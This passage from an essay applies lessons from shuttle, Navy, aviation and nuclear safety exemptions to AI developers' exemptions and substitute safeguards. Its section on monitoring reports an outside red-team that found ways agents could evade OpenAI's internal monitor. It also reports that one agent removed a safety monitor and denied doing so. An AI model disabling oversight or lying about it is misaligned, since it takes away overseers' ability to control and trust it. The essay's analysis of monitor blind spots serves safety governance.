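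Others put more blame on the managers. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, recounts the commission's conclusion that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous and failed to tell senior officials. Some people at both organizations did not find the damage normal. Marshall engineers had objected to the joint in writing in the late 1970s, and in July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his company of a possible "catastrophe of the highest order". Schedule pressure also mattered. Before Columbia's last flight, managers were working toward a fixed date in February 2004 for a major addition to the space station, and a long delay to the next shuttle flight would have put that date at risk.

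Vaughan's account fits the official documents best. In August 1985, less than three weeks after Boisjoly's warning, Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that it was safe to keep flying the existing design. Vaughan's account explains the private beliefs of worried people less well. The Columbia board mostly sided with Vaughan and thought Feynman's comparison of the O-ring decisions to Russian roulette could be made only in hindsight, because a person playing roulette knows that death may be imminent.

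A developer can write its rules without settling this dispute. If the rules bar a rationale from using an earlier approval as evidence, sincere managers have to look at the problem again and cynical ones have to put a false claim in writing.

### What a clean record can show

The argument from past success can be tested with simple statistics. Suppose every flight has the same unknown chance *p* of destroying the shuttle, and the flights are independent. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a loss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest loss rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

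- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For a long record, the answer is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Uses without a loss | Highest loss rate compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 (shuttle flights before Challenger) | 12% |
| 87 (flights between the two accidents) | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These are upper limits, not best guesses. But if the true loss rate had been 2%, NASA would have had a 62% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, and a 17% chance of completing the next 87. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to demonstrate the managers' figure from its flight record alone.

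The calculation also assumes that the next flight will be like the earlier ones, but Challenger's joint was 22 degrees colder than any that had flown before.

AI developers can make the same argument by pointing out that a model has caused no incidents since its release. Suppose a developer releases a model without a required safeguard against hacking, and after six months it has had 200 million conversations and no known disaster. The upper limit on the chance of disaster is then about 1 in 67 million per conversation. But almost all of those users were writing emails or fixing spreadsheets. If only ten people seriously tried to use the model for a major attack, the limit should be calculated from those ten attempts, and each could have had up to a 26% chance of success. If the developer would have heard about only half of the successful attacks, the limit rises to 52%.

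In practice, the developer does not know how many people tried. Some may have received help they have not used yet, and a new way around the model's refusals could make next month unlike the last six. A clean record is much better evidence about common, visible failures. If a model has handled millions of file operations for customers who would complain about lost files, the lack of complaints is worth citing.

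Near misses usually reveal more than the absence of disasters. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. According to the Rogers Commission, damage occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. AI developers have comparable data from blocked attacks, successful bypasses and monitoring alerts. They should compare these incidents with uneventful cases to find out how they differ.

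### Artemis II: a better rationale for a flawed heat shield

After Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, NASA again had to decide whether to fly with a known flaw. The Orion capsule had returned safely, but charred material had broken off its heat shield in 103 places. NASA planned to send four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II with a nearly identical shield.

This time, NASA and an independent review team first established why the material had broken off. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and then dipped again. According to jatan.space, a site that covers lunar exploration, the shield's outer material was not porous enough to let gas escape during this kind of re-entry, so pressure built up and cracked it. NASA's earlier ground tests had missed the problem because they heated the material more than the flight did. The stronger heating made the charred layer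 porous enough to let the gas out. NASA reproduced the cracking with gentler heating, in an investigation that included 121 tests. AI developers could make the same mistake by assuming that a model that passes a harsh test will be safe in milder conditions.

Based on this explanation, NASA kept the shield but changed the re-entry path to limit heat buildup. It then considered what would happen if the explanation was wrong and large pieces came off anyway. Engineers heated the bare structure under the shield and concluded that it would hold long enough to protect the crew.

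Some experts remained worried. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the review team, believed the flight was safe but called the shield "deviant" and not one that NASA would want to give its astronauts, according to KQ2, a local television station. In January 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited Olivas and another former astronaut, Charles Camarda, to question the engineers in front of two reporters. *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, apparently Camarda's own account, rejects NASA's claim that its analysis was conservative and likens it to the reasoning before both shuttle accidents. At the meeting, a retired NASA researcher offered to build a more complete model but admitted that even that model could not predict when pieces would break off.

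That was a serious objection, because it meant that NASA could not fully calculate its safety margin and had to rely partly on tests and judgment. The critics got a real hearing, but it probably came too late to change the outcome. According to Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis 2 manned despite heat shield questions*, Isaacman said at the start of the meeting that he accepted the decision to fly.

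The crew launched on April 1, 2026 and splashed down safely on April 10. In October, NASA (2026) reported that the shield had performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reported that material had come off in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and that testing was continuing.

The safe return proves very little by itself, since one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The drop from 103 damaged places to nine is better evidence, because NASA's explanation implied that the new path would reduce the damage. But this is one flight on one path, and the explanation may be incomplete, since some material came off anyway. The result also doesn't resolve Camarda's objection about what NASA could calculate. If NASA treats nine damaged places as normal on a later flight, it will be reasoning as it did about the O-rings.

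### What a rationale needs

A rationale should begin with the purpose of the requirement. The 1977 shuttle rule existed so that a crew could survive one failure. If the writers of the 1983 waiver had started there, they would have had to explain what would happen when the first ring failed, a question NASA had already answered in its own classification. For an AI developer, the purpose of outside testing is usually to have people with nothing to gain from the release try to break the model. A second round of internal tests does not achieve that, however thorough it is.

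The rationale must next give a mechanism, which explains why the harm will not happen even though the requirement is not met. The Artemis II rationale had one, while the Columbia slide consisted mostly of reassurance. Whoever writes the rationale should also check whether the proposed remedy creates a new problem, as the higher-pressure leak check did. Mechanisms are harder to find in AI because nobody can fully explain why a model refuses a request. A developer's argument is therefore stronger if it depends on something outside the model. For example, an engineer can check that a model has no network connection, but showing that a model with a connection will never misuse it is much harder.

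The evidence should come from work done for this decision, on this version of the model and in the conditions in which people will use it. A reviewer can test this by crossing out every sentence that only reports an earlier approval or a lack of past problems, then looking at what remains. Very little of the Columbia slide would remain. Earlier results can still count if the conditions were the same and the test could have revealed the problem.

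A developer should also state in advance what finding would overturn its rationale. Thiokol could have used its maximum erosion figure of 0.090 inches. When a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, Mulloy attributed the result to the leak check and kept relying on the analysis for the other joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told him that the result should have cast doubt on that analysis too. He may have been sincere, but he had imposed the launch constraint and could waive it himself. If the stated finding occurs, the rationale should lapse, and the developer should not rely on a new one until the original approvers have considered it.

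Finally, the rationale should include dissent in the dissenters' own words, with a reply, and the objections should stay attached when someone shortens the document for senior approvers. Thiokol's 18 pages included the warning about cold, but the single page that headquarters saw did not. Bob Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, thought the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. When the commission asked whether he had told anyone, he said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." This rule could produce many trivial objections, but an approver can skim those in a few minutes.

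The invented sentences below show the difference for a developer that wants to release a model before an outside test of its misuse filter.

| Part | Weak version | Version that a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Outside testing is a best practice." | "We require outside testers because the people who built the filter may miss its weaknesses." |
| Mechanism | "Misuse is unlikely." | "For now, only 40 vetted companies can use the model, and the hacking tools are switched off on our servers." |
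| Evidence | "The last version had no incidents." | "On March 3, two engineers from another team tried to turn the tools on from a customer account, using this version, and failed. Their log is attached." |
| Overturning finding | "We will continue to monitor the situation." | "If anyone turns the tools on from a customer account, this rationale lapses and we suspend access." |
| Dissent | "The team discussed the risks in full." | "One reviewer objected that we vetted the companies but not their employees. Her note and our reply are attached." |

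A rationale like this can fit on two pages, with the data attached. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand, and written by people who know the equipment well. An approver can't find the weak step in an argument that is too long to read, or in a slide like the one for Columbia, which leaves out too much.

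## Substitute safeguards and expiry dates

A rationale often relies on something the developer will do instead of meeting the requirement. Engineers call this a compensating measure. In the invented example, the developer limited its model to 40 vetted companies and switched off the hacking tools. A compensating measure makes an exemption tolerable only while it works, and usually only for a short time.

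### How a temporary exemption should work

Suppose a framework requires the developer to check the identity of anyone who uses a model's advanced hacking functions. The checking system will not be ready until March, but the developer wants to release the model in January.

The substitute has to cover the same hazard as the missing safeguard. For example, if the missing safeguard is an identity check that keeps anonymous attackers away from a model's hacking functions, the developer could instead limit those functions to business customers whose staff it can already name. Answering abuse reports faster would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't replace the check because it would help only after an attack. A reviewer can test a substitute by writing down, step by step, one way the harm could happen and asking which step the substitute would stop.

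Somebody then has to show that the substitute safeguard works on this model before release. In this case, an engineer from another team could try to reach the hacking functions from an ordinary account.

The exemption also needs an end date, say March 31, and the developer should decide in January what will happen on that date. If the identity system isn't ready by then, the developer turns off the hacking functions for everybody. The exemption should end sooner if a fact the approver relied on stops being true. For example, if the developer decides in February to offer the functions to individuals, it can no longer argue that it knows all the users, and the exemption should end that day.

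### The Navy's mitigation plans

In 2017 two American destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships. The Fitzgerald lost seven sailors in a collision with a container ship on June 17, and the John S. McCain lost ten in a collision with a tanker near Singapore on August 21. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) examined both, along with a third collision and a grounding earlier that year.

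Navy crews had to earn certifications in skills such as seamanship and air warfare, and crews in Japan had to renew them every 24 months. If a certification lapsed and the crew could not quickly regain it, the ship had to write a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan. The plan explained why the crew could not certify, what risks this created, how the ship would reduce them (typically with extra supervision or borrowed specialists), and when the crew would complete the certification. Headquarters was supposed to consider the plan when it assigned missions. The procedure was good on paper, and the Navy expected to need it rarely.

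In January 2015, 7% of the certifications held by US Navy cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired. By June 2017, 37% had expired, and more than two-thirds of those had been out of date for at least five months. These figures come from *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare, according to CNN (2017).

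The Navy's review found that nearly every ship in Japan had at least one expired certification, with a mitigation plan for each. The plans had become an "administrative acknowledgement" of the lapse. Almost all of them cited a lack of training time and rescheduled the training as the mitigation. Future training doesn't help a crew avoid other ships in the meantime. The plans set an end date for the lapse, but they should have included a measure to compensate for it until then.

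The end dates were weak too. Pendleton reported that the planned schedules for these ships gave 67% of their time to deployment, 33% to maintenance and none to training, compared with 26% for training on ships based in the United States. The GAO had recommended a sustainable schedule in May 2015, and the Defense Department agreed, but a revised schedule for the cruisers and destroyers in Japan was still under review in August 2017. Their average time at sea rose from 116 days in 2015 to 162 in 2016, so crews had to fit the promised training around more missions.

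When a certification expired, the ship could keep sailing. The Navy had an automatic expiry date, but the only automatic consequence was another document.

Nobody independent oversaw the certifications. The commander of the Seventh Fleet, who needed ships for missions, had the authority to send out uncertified ones. The U.S. Navy concluded that these decisions relied too heavily on the existence of an accepted plan. That left each captain to handle the risk with whatever measures he thought suitable. Because the ships kept completing their missions safely, headquarters became more confident in its earlier decisions, much as NASA had with the O-rings.

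Two of the McCain's officers had recommended calling up the special team for difficult waters at 5 a.m. on the day of the collision, when the ship would enter a busy shipping lane. The captain put this off until 6 so that the crew could rest, and planned to stay on the bridge himself as a compensating measure. He arrived at 1:15 and was still there when the tanker struck at 5:24.

But the main danger was that the sailors at the controls did not know how to use them, and a captain standing nearby could not easily fix that. He ordered them to split steering and speed control between two stations. They moved the steering to the other station by mistake, thought it had failed, and slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, which made the ship turn faster toward the tanker. Three sailors on watch were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which was under repair. The McCain had listed two of them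 as qualified from the day they arrived, without any new training or test. Borrowed staff are a reasonable substitute only if somebody checks that they can operate the ship they are joining.

The review blamed the collisions mostly on poor seamanship and leadership aboard the ships, so the lapsed certifications were not the sole cause. None of the four ships in the year's accidents had a current surface warfare certification, but certifying them might not have revealed much. When assessors tested the Fitzgerald's navigation in February 2017, they noted communication problems in most of the exercises but left them out of their summary. An AI developer could make both mistakes by using a weak test and then excusing models from it.

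The Navy canceled all the mitigation plans in October 2017 and began assessing each ship afresh. In 2018 it also set up a separate command to ensure that ships based in Japan were ready for sea. Anyone who wants to operate outside the surface force's guidance must now notify a four-star fleet commander, according to the U.S. Navy (2019). Canceling every plan was crude, since some presumably contained useful measures, but it forced the Navy to find out which ships were safe. The new notification rule is weaker than a requirement for permission, though it does mean that a senior officer can no longer claim not to have known.

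### An exception for sensitive missions

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter was not using ADS-B Out, a system that broadcasts an aircraft's position to controllers and nearby aircraft.

US rules require most aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast. The NTSB (2026), which investigates transportation accidents, explained that sensitive missions are exempt if broadcasting could compromise their security. This exemption makes sense because anyone with a cheap receiver can follow the signal. But the Army brigade's standard procedure was not to broadcast "when on a mission", sensitive or not. The helicopter's flight that night was a pilot's annual evaluation with night-vision goggles, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service.

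The NTSB's evidence suggests that the exception had become routine in this brigade. The brigade's procedure made flying without broadcasting the default for all training flights, not just those where the Army could argue that crews needed to practice for secret missions. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that the Defense Department had gone "far beyond the letter and spirit" of the exemption. She also asked how often the department had used it since 2019 and whether anyone had audited its use. Without a count of how often an exception is used, a commander may not notice that it has become normal practice.

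As a substitute, the brigade's helicopters used an ordinary transponder, which sends controllers an identifying code and the aircraft's altitude. The NTSB found that the missing broadcast made no difference to the altitude information controllers received. But the broadcast also lets other pilots with the right receiver see where an aircraft is, and the transponder was a poor replacement for that.

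It is uncertain how much the missing broadcast mattered in this accident, because the airliner had no receiver for such broadcasts. AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Blames ‘Systemic Failures’ For Deadly D.C. Collision* reported that a collision-warning system using such a receiver could have first alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. Without that system, the helicopter's broadcast would not have given them this warning.

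The procedure also restricted crews from changing transponder modes in flight. A crew that took off over open country without broadcasting would therefore still not be broadcasting when it crossed an airport's approach path, where broadcasting was most useful. The exemption specified no event that would end it early, and near misses did not lead anyone to end it, although the House Oversight Committee (2025) cited FAA figures showing 30 near midair collisions around the airport since 1987, a third of them involving military aircraft.

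Daleo reported that after the accident, the FAA began requiring every aircraft in the airport's main controlled airspace to broadcast its position. This rule is much better because it depends on where the aircraft is, which anyone can check, rather than on how a unit describes its mission. The U.S. Senate's *Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform Act* (2025) would have directed the FAA to clarify the exception nationwide.

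### Monitoring as a substitute

When an AI developer lacks a required safeguard, it will usually offer monitoring instead. Another AI system checks what the model does and flags anything suspicious for people to review. A developer can add monitoring without retraining the model, and ordinary users hardly notice it.

Reviewing a model's activity after the fact suits some hazards better than others. If a company's own agent copies files it should not have, a review an hour later may still allow staff to limit the damage. That review would be too late if a customer had obtained a working attack on a hospital's computers, so the developer needs a monitor that can block the model's answer.

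Monitoring may also be something the developer is already required to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes it as one of several layers of protection, alongside training the model to behave well, isolating it from other systems and blocking dangerous actions. If one of the other layers is missing, the developer can't count the monitoring it already had to do as a substitute. It would need to add further protection, such as reviewing every session instead of a sample.

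*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside examination of how well OpenAI monitored its internal agents. Starting on July 21, 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, studied OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions and interviewed about a dozen staff. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the monitor covered and whether an agent could evade it.

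METR estimated that 75% to 94% of agent activity from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Constantin's *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (2026) puts the figure for internal coding agents at 99.2%. But a gap left about 10% of those agents' eligible activity unreviewed from May to July. OpenAI's staff had found the gap themselves and fixed it during the exercise. The monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. The researchers found several ways an agent could have avoided the monitor, one of which would have hidden hundreds of its actions.

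OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. A week after the findings came out, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a layered system that the company tests with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits and attempts to evade it. OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders look this closely and publish unflattering results. Still, a developer should retest a patched monitor before relying on it. Constantin also reported that one of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

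If OpenAI had granted an exemption in June because its monitor would catch any misbehavior, the approver would have overestimated the monitor's coverage. A rationale that doesn't depend on the monitor alone can still hold if the monitor has some flaws. In a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, METR (2026) found several new weaknesses, but none severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

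### Testing the substitute first

A monitor prevents harm only if it sees the action, recognizes the problem and alerts somebody who responds in time. Suppose, for illustration, that it sees 85% of a model's activity, flags 90% of the harmful actions it sees, and staff act in time on 80% of those flags:

- Share of harmful actions stopped: 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 61%

About four in ten harmful actions would get through, even though none of the three figures looks alarming. The developer should compare this with what the missing safeguard would have done. If that safeguard would have stopped 95% of harmful actions, the monitor is a poor substitute, and the developer needs to limit the release or add another measure.

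The calculation also assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly across the model's activity. An attacker who knows which 15% the monitor does not cover will act there, and the monitor will stop none of the attacks. Testers should therefore spend more time looking for blind spots than measuring average coverage.

The share of harmful actions that the monitor recognizes is the hardest to estimate, because the ones it misses mostly leave no record. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor missed problems in ordinary use. A developer can get a partial answer by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor flags. If it flags all 60 of them, the miss rate could still be nearly 5% under the formula for clean records. The monitor would have to flag about 300 in a row to bring that upper limit below 1%.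 Even then, the result applies only to actions like the planted ones, so people who did not build the monitor should design some of them.

Some of the tests should take place at inconvenient times. If the monitor sends an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and nobody responds until Monday, the substitute safeguard has failed even though the monitor worked.

### Events that end an exemption

For an AI model, at least five kinds of event should end an exemption before its end date.

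| Event | Why the approval no longer holds |
|---|---|
| The model gains a new tool, or customers can fine-tune it | The model can now do things, or exist in versions, that the approver did not consider. |
| The developer releases it more widely | Staff who could read every alert from 40 companies cannot do so for a million users. |
| A better test becomes available | The developer can no longer argue that it skipped the test because no good one existed. |
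| An incident occurs, or the substitute fails a test | The evidence now contradicts the rationale. |
| The developer trains a successor from the model | The successor may inherit the weakness, but the evidence was about the earlier model. |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited internal use of a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had not caught. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole tasks. If an exemption specified in writing which events would end it, such a pause would be automatic, and nobody would have to argue for it while colleagues were waiting to use the model.

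The developer should describe each event clearly enough that staff can agree on whether it has happened. For example, "more than 100 customer organizations" is better than "a significant increase in use", which could lead to the kind of argument that OpenAI had over long-range autonomy. Where possible, software should enforce the limit. If an exemption depends on the model having no web access, the system that grants web access can check for the exemption and deny access.

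Making an exemption expire when a better test becomes available takes a little more care, because researchers publish new tests constantly and an exemption that ended every time one appeared would be useless. The developer could name the missing test in advance, or have the approver review new methods once a month.

### Automatic expiry or another signature

On its end date, an exemption can lapse automatically or continue if somebody signs a renewal. Automatic expiry gives the team a strong reason to finish the missing work, but it can also harm people who depend on the model, such as security staff who use it to repair flaws. An approver who must choose between cutting them off and extending the exemption by a month will probably extend it.

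The developer can make expiry easier to enforce by choosing a limited fallback when it grants the exemption. In the identity-check example, the developer turns off only the hacking functions on March 31, and customers know this from the start.

Renewal by signature allows for harmless delays, such as when an outside tester falls ill and needs two more weeks. But approvers get used to signing. Mulloy waived the shuttle's launch constraint for six flights in a row, and temporary fire precautions at some American nuclear plants lasted for years. Even if an approver refused one renewal in ten, 53% of exemptions would still be in force after six renewals. If each renewal lasted three months, those exemptions would run for at least 18 months past their original end date.

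Combining the two is probably best. The exemption lapses unless someone renews it, and each renewal requires a new test of the substitute, an explanation of why the work is late and a signature from someone more senior than the last signatory. After two renewals, the developer should have to meet the requirement or openly propose changing it. This would sometimes force a developer to withdraw a function that was doing no harm, but that seems acceptable because it makes end dates credible.

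An exemption should last about as long as the missing work will take. The EU Code allows six months to replace a lost reference model, which is already a long time for a frontier model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after the first Astra, so a one-year exemption could easily outlast the model it was written for.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, so an end date on an exemption cannot work. The developer should treat any exemption for such a release as permanent and approve it only if the risk would be acceptable without the safeguard for as long as anyone uses the model.

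## How exemptions add up

An approver usually considers one exemption at a time. She may grant thirty in a year, each with a sound rationale, a working substitute and an end date, without learning their combined effect. Auditors who counted exemptions on the Space Shuttle, at American nuclear plants and on a military aircraft found that the people in charge often did not know the combined effect either.

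### Why small risks grow

Suppose a developer has thirty exemptions in force, each on a different hazard, and each adds 0.2% a year to the chance of a serious incident. If the hazards are independent, the developer's chance of avoiding all of these incidents is 0.998 multiplied by itself thirty times:

- Chance of at least one extra incident in a year: 1 − 0.998^30 ≈ 5.8%

The total rises with the number of exemptions and with how long they last.

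| Exemptions in force | Added chance of an incident in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 5.8% | 26% |
| 100 | 18% | 63% |

These figures are invented, and no developer can measure a risk of 0.2% in an AI model. But a developer that rejected only exemptions that each added more than 0.5% would approve all thirty.

Exemptions that affect the same hazard can do more damage because their effects multiply. Suppose an attacker has to get past a misuse filter and then a monitor that can block the model's answer. Each fails 5% of the time when it meets its requirement and 20% of the time under an exemption.

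| Exemptions granted | Filter fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Filter only | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Monitor only | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Each team can truthfully tell its approver that its own exemption raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.25% to 1%. With both exemptions, the chance is 4%, sixteen times the original figure. This combined effect is easy to miss because teams often cite each other's safeguards. The filter team writes that the monitor will catch what the filter misses, and the monitor team writes that the filter stops most attacks anyway. Approving one team's exemption makes the other team's statement inaccurate.

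The 4% figure also assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. They may not, particularly if the developer built both from the same model, because wording that fools one may fool the other. Suppose 5% of attacks use a trick that beats both safeguards, and each safeguard still fails 20% of the time overall. On the remaining attacks, each then fails about 15.8% of the time:

- Chance that both fail: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 × 0.158 ≈ 7.4%

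That is nearly double the 4%. In the extreme case, every attack that beats the filter also beats the monitor, so the monitor adds nothing and both fail together 20% of the time. If the safeguards had always failed together, the exemptions would have raised the risk only fourfold, from 5% to 20%, but the developer's initial risk would have been 5% instead of the 0.25% it believed.

The risks of the thirty separate hazards sum to 6%, so if each estimate is right, the chance of at least one incident is at most 6%, even if the hazards share causes. But a shared cause makes several incidents at once more likely, and it can also make the estimates wrong. For example, five rationales might each assume that the same two engineers will be free to respond to an alert. If two alerts arrive together, none of the five estimates holds.

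### Fire exemptions at nuclear plants

Fire-safety exemptions at American nuclear plants are an example of exemptions with causes and people in common. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and impaired the reactor's cooling. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, ordered plants to protect at least one full set of the cables and equipment needed for a safe shutdown. Many older plants could not meet the new rules as written, so the NRC exempted those that could show equivalent safety by other means.

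According to GAO's *Fire Protection* (2000), the NRC granted more than 1,300 of these exemptions, most of them between 1983 and 1987. It did not consider their cumulative effect at any plant until June 1998. NRC staff said they had no tool for doing so until the plants had finished assessing their fire risks.

The NRC looked at 169 exemptions at 13 plants and judged that 143 created a small or very small risk. It found five potentially significant because the plants had not installed automatic fire suppression in high-risk areas. It could not judge the other 21 because the plants' assessments lacked the necessary information. The NRC also assessed each exemption individually, so its results don't fully show how exemptions interact.

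Eight years later, GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) reported that the NRC had no central database of exemptions or of the interim measures that plants had relied on for long periods. GAO now put the number of exemptions at about 900. The two totals may count different things, but an outsider could not easily check this without a central list.

The number of exemptions was also a poor measure of how much they covered. Many allowed "operator manual actions", in which a worker does by hand what protected equipment should do automatically, such as turning a valve. One site relied on 584 of these actions, which the NRC had approved under 15 exemptions. Staff at one site said they would have to complete more than 20 manual actions within 25 minutes of a fire. Having a worker turn one valve may be a reasonable substitute for protecting a cable, but an approver who reviews each action separately can't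 tell whether a night shift could manage twenty of them in a smoke-filled building.

Many of the manual actions originated with a faulty fire-resistant material called Thermo-Lag, which weakened the same layer of protection across much of the industry. Utilities had installed it at more than 85 plants, and it turned out not to withstand fire for as long as the rules required. NRC and plant officials told GAO that most of the reactors using manual actions had started doing so in the mid-1990s in response to this failure.

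Plants had also typically planned for fires to cause short circuits one at a time. Industry tests in 2001 showed that a fire could cause several at once or in quick succession, making safety equipment start or malfunction while operators were trying to shut the reactor down.

None of this led to a disaster. Plants reported 125 fires between 1995 and 2007, and according to the NRC, none threatened a safe shutdown. This record supports the NRC's view that plants had enough layers of protection to tolerate some weak ones. But the evidence is limited, because most of the fires broke out away from the critical equipment or while the reactor was shut down for refueling. Even if all 125 fires had tested these protections, the record would be compatible with up to a 2.4% chance that the next fire would threaten a safe shutdown.

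GAO recommended a central database of exemptions. NRC (2008) replied that it had evaluated every exemption to ensure equivalent safety, and agreed to build the database. According to GAO, NRC finished it in December 2009. GAO's follow-up, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), described it as an online document that identifies the records of approved exemptions. The document helps an inspector find the paperwork for one plant, but it would not by itself show which exemptions weaken the same layer of protection.

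The NRC rejected GAO's other main proposal, to limit how long plants could rely on interim measures such as fire watches, in which staff patrol for signs of fire. One reactor had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals. In April 2009 the NRC told Congress that adequate interim measures gave comparable protection "regardless of how long" plants used them.

This is a fair defense of a single fire watch, but it is less convincing for a plant with many, since they all depend on people noticing a fire in time. The NRC started tracking measures older than 18 months, and GAO reported that the number of plant areas relying on them rose between June and December 2011. NRC officials believed plants were using them while fixing the problem of simultaneous short circuits, but had not done an analysis to confirm this. By August 2012, the officials were no longer certain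 the number would fall.

### Shuttle waivers that managers could not see

NASA kept a list of its waivers, but the list had become too large for managers to use. For the shuttle program, NASA tracked 5,396 critical items, including 4,222 whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that 3,233 of those 4,222 items, about 77%, had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, so many were probably unavoidable. But NASA had left more than 36% of the waivers, over 1,100, unreviewed for ten years.

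Only the most expert users could work the waiver section of the database. Nobody in the shuttle program's management was responsible for combining the risks of the different subsystems into one assessment. Since 2001, NASA had not required Boeing, which did the hazard analysis, to consider the shuttle as a whole. Nobody was responsible for noticing if one waiver weakened a part and another weakened its backup in a different subsystem.

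At least five oversight groups had criticized NASA's waiver system, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005). A 1988 review after the Challenger accident found that the agency had few formal and consistent criteria for approving or rejecting waivers. After an engine malfunctioned during a launch in 1999, the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team wrote that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, "makes the risks accepted for launch invisible" to the program's managers (quoted in Kelly, 2005).

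Accounts of the shuttle program give three very different totals, because they count different things.

| Total | Who reported it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,672 | The newspaper Florida Today, in 2003 | Waivers for flaws in critical systems when Columbia launched for the last time, twice as many as when Challenger did |
| 3,233 | The Columbia board, in 2003 | Critical items with a waiver whose failure could destroy the shuttle |
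| Nearly 6,000 | Shuttle program officials, in 2005 | Waivers of any engineering or safety requirement, including obsolete ones and duplicates |

The difference between the two smaller totals is harder to explain, because both concern flaws that could destroy the shuttle. One waiver may have covered several items. The board's figure also includes parts that had a backup, which the newspaper may have left out.

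After the Columbia accident, NASA spent two years reviewing every waiver and reduced the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500. It had also purged its waivers after Challenger, and most of the waivers it had in 2003 dated from that time. A purge helps once, but the list becomes outdated again unless somebody has to keep reviewing it.

### The Osprey's old risks

Even a short, readable list does little good if nobody has to act on it. The V-22 Osprey is a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. According to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), four Osprey accidents since 2022 had killed 20 service members.

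The office that runs the Osprey program had identified only 79 safety risks in the aircraft and its systems since 2010, few enough for a manager to read in an afternoon. By June 2025, it had closed 45 of its assessments of these risks and left 34 unresolved. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, testimony to Congress on GAO's findings, gives the details:

- In 19 cases, the office had identified the risk but had not yet analyzed it or responded with a fix.
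- It was monitoring the other 15. Six of these were general risks of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the program had accepted for the life of the aircraft.
- Leaving out those six, the median age of the unresolved assessments was about nine years, and 17 of the 28 had been unresolved for between six and 14 years.

An aircraft with an unresolved risk assessment still flies with the hazard, as it would under a waiver, even though nobody has necessarily agreed to accept the risk. Among Department of the Navy aircraft, the Osprey had the second-highest number of unresolved "catastrophic" risks, and those risks had gone unresolved the longest on average.

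The Navy's own review of the program, published the same month as GAO's report, concluded that the aircraft's cumulative risk had been growing since it entered service. The review made 34 recommendations.

Some of the delay was justified, because the engineering was difficult and funding priorities kept changing. But nobody was clearly responsible for periodically reviewing progress and reporting on it to the units that flew the aircraft, which also made the list less useful to crews. In November 2023, an Osprey crashed off Japan and killed all eight people aboard. Investigators found that the program office had not shared the findings of earlier risk assessments of the gearbox that drives the rotors, so the services had less opportunity to change their guidance and training.

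A critic could argue that GAO misread why Ospreys crash. Of the 242 causes reported for serious accidents, 138 were human errors during operations and only 73 were part failures. The Osprey program might therefore have had most of the accidents even if it had closed every old assessment. GAO also relied on just 18 serious accidents over two years to find that accident rates had risen.

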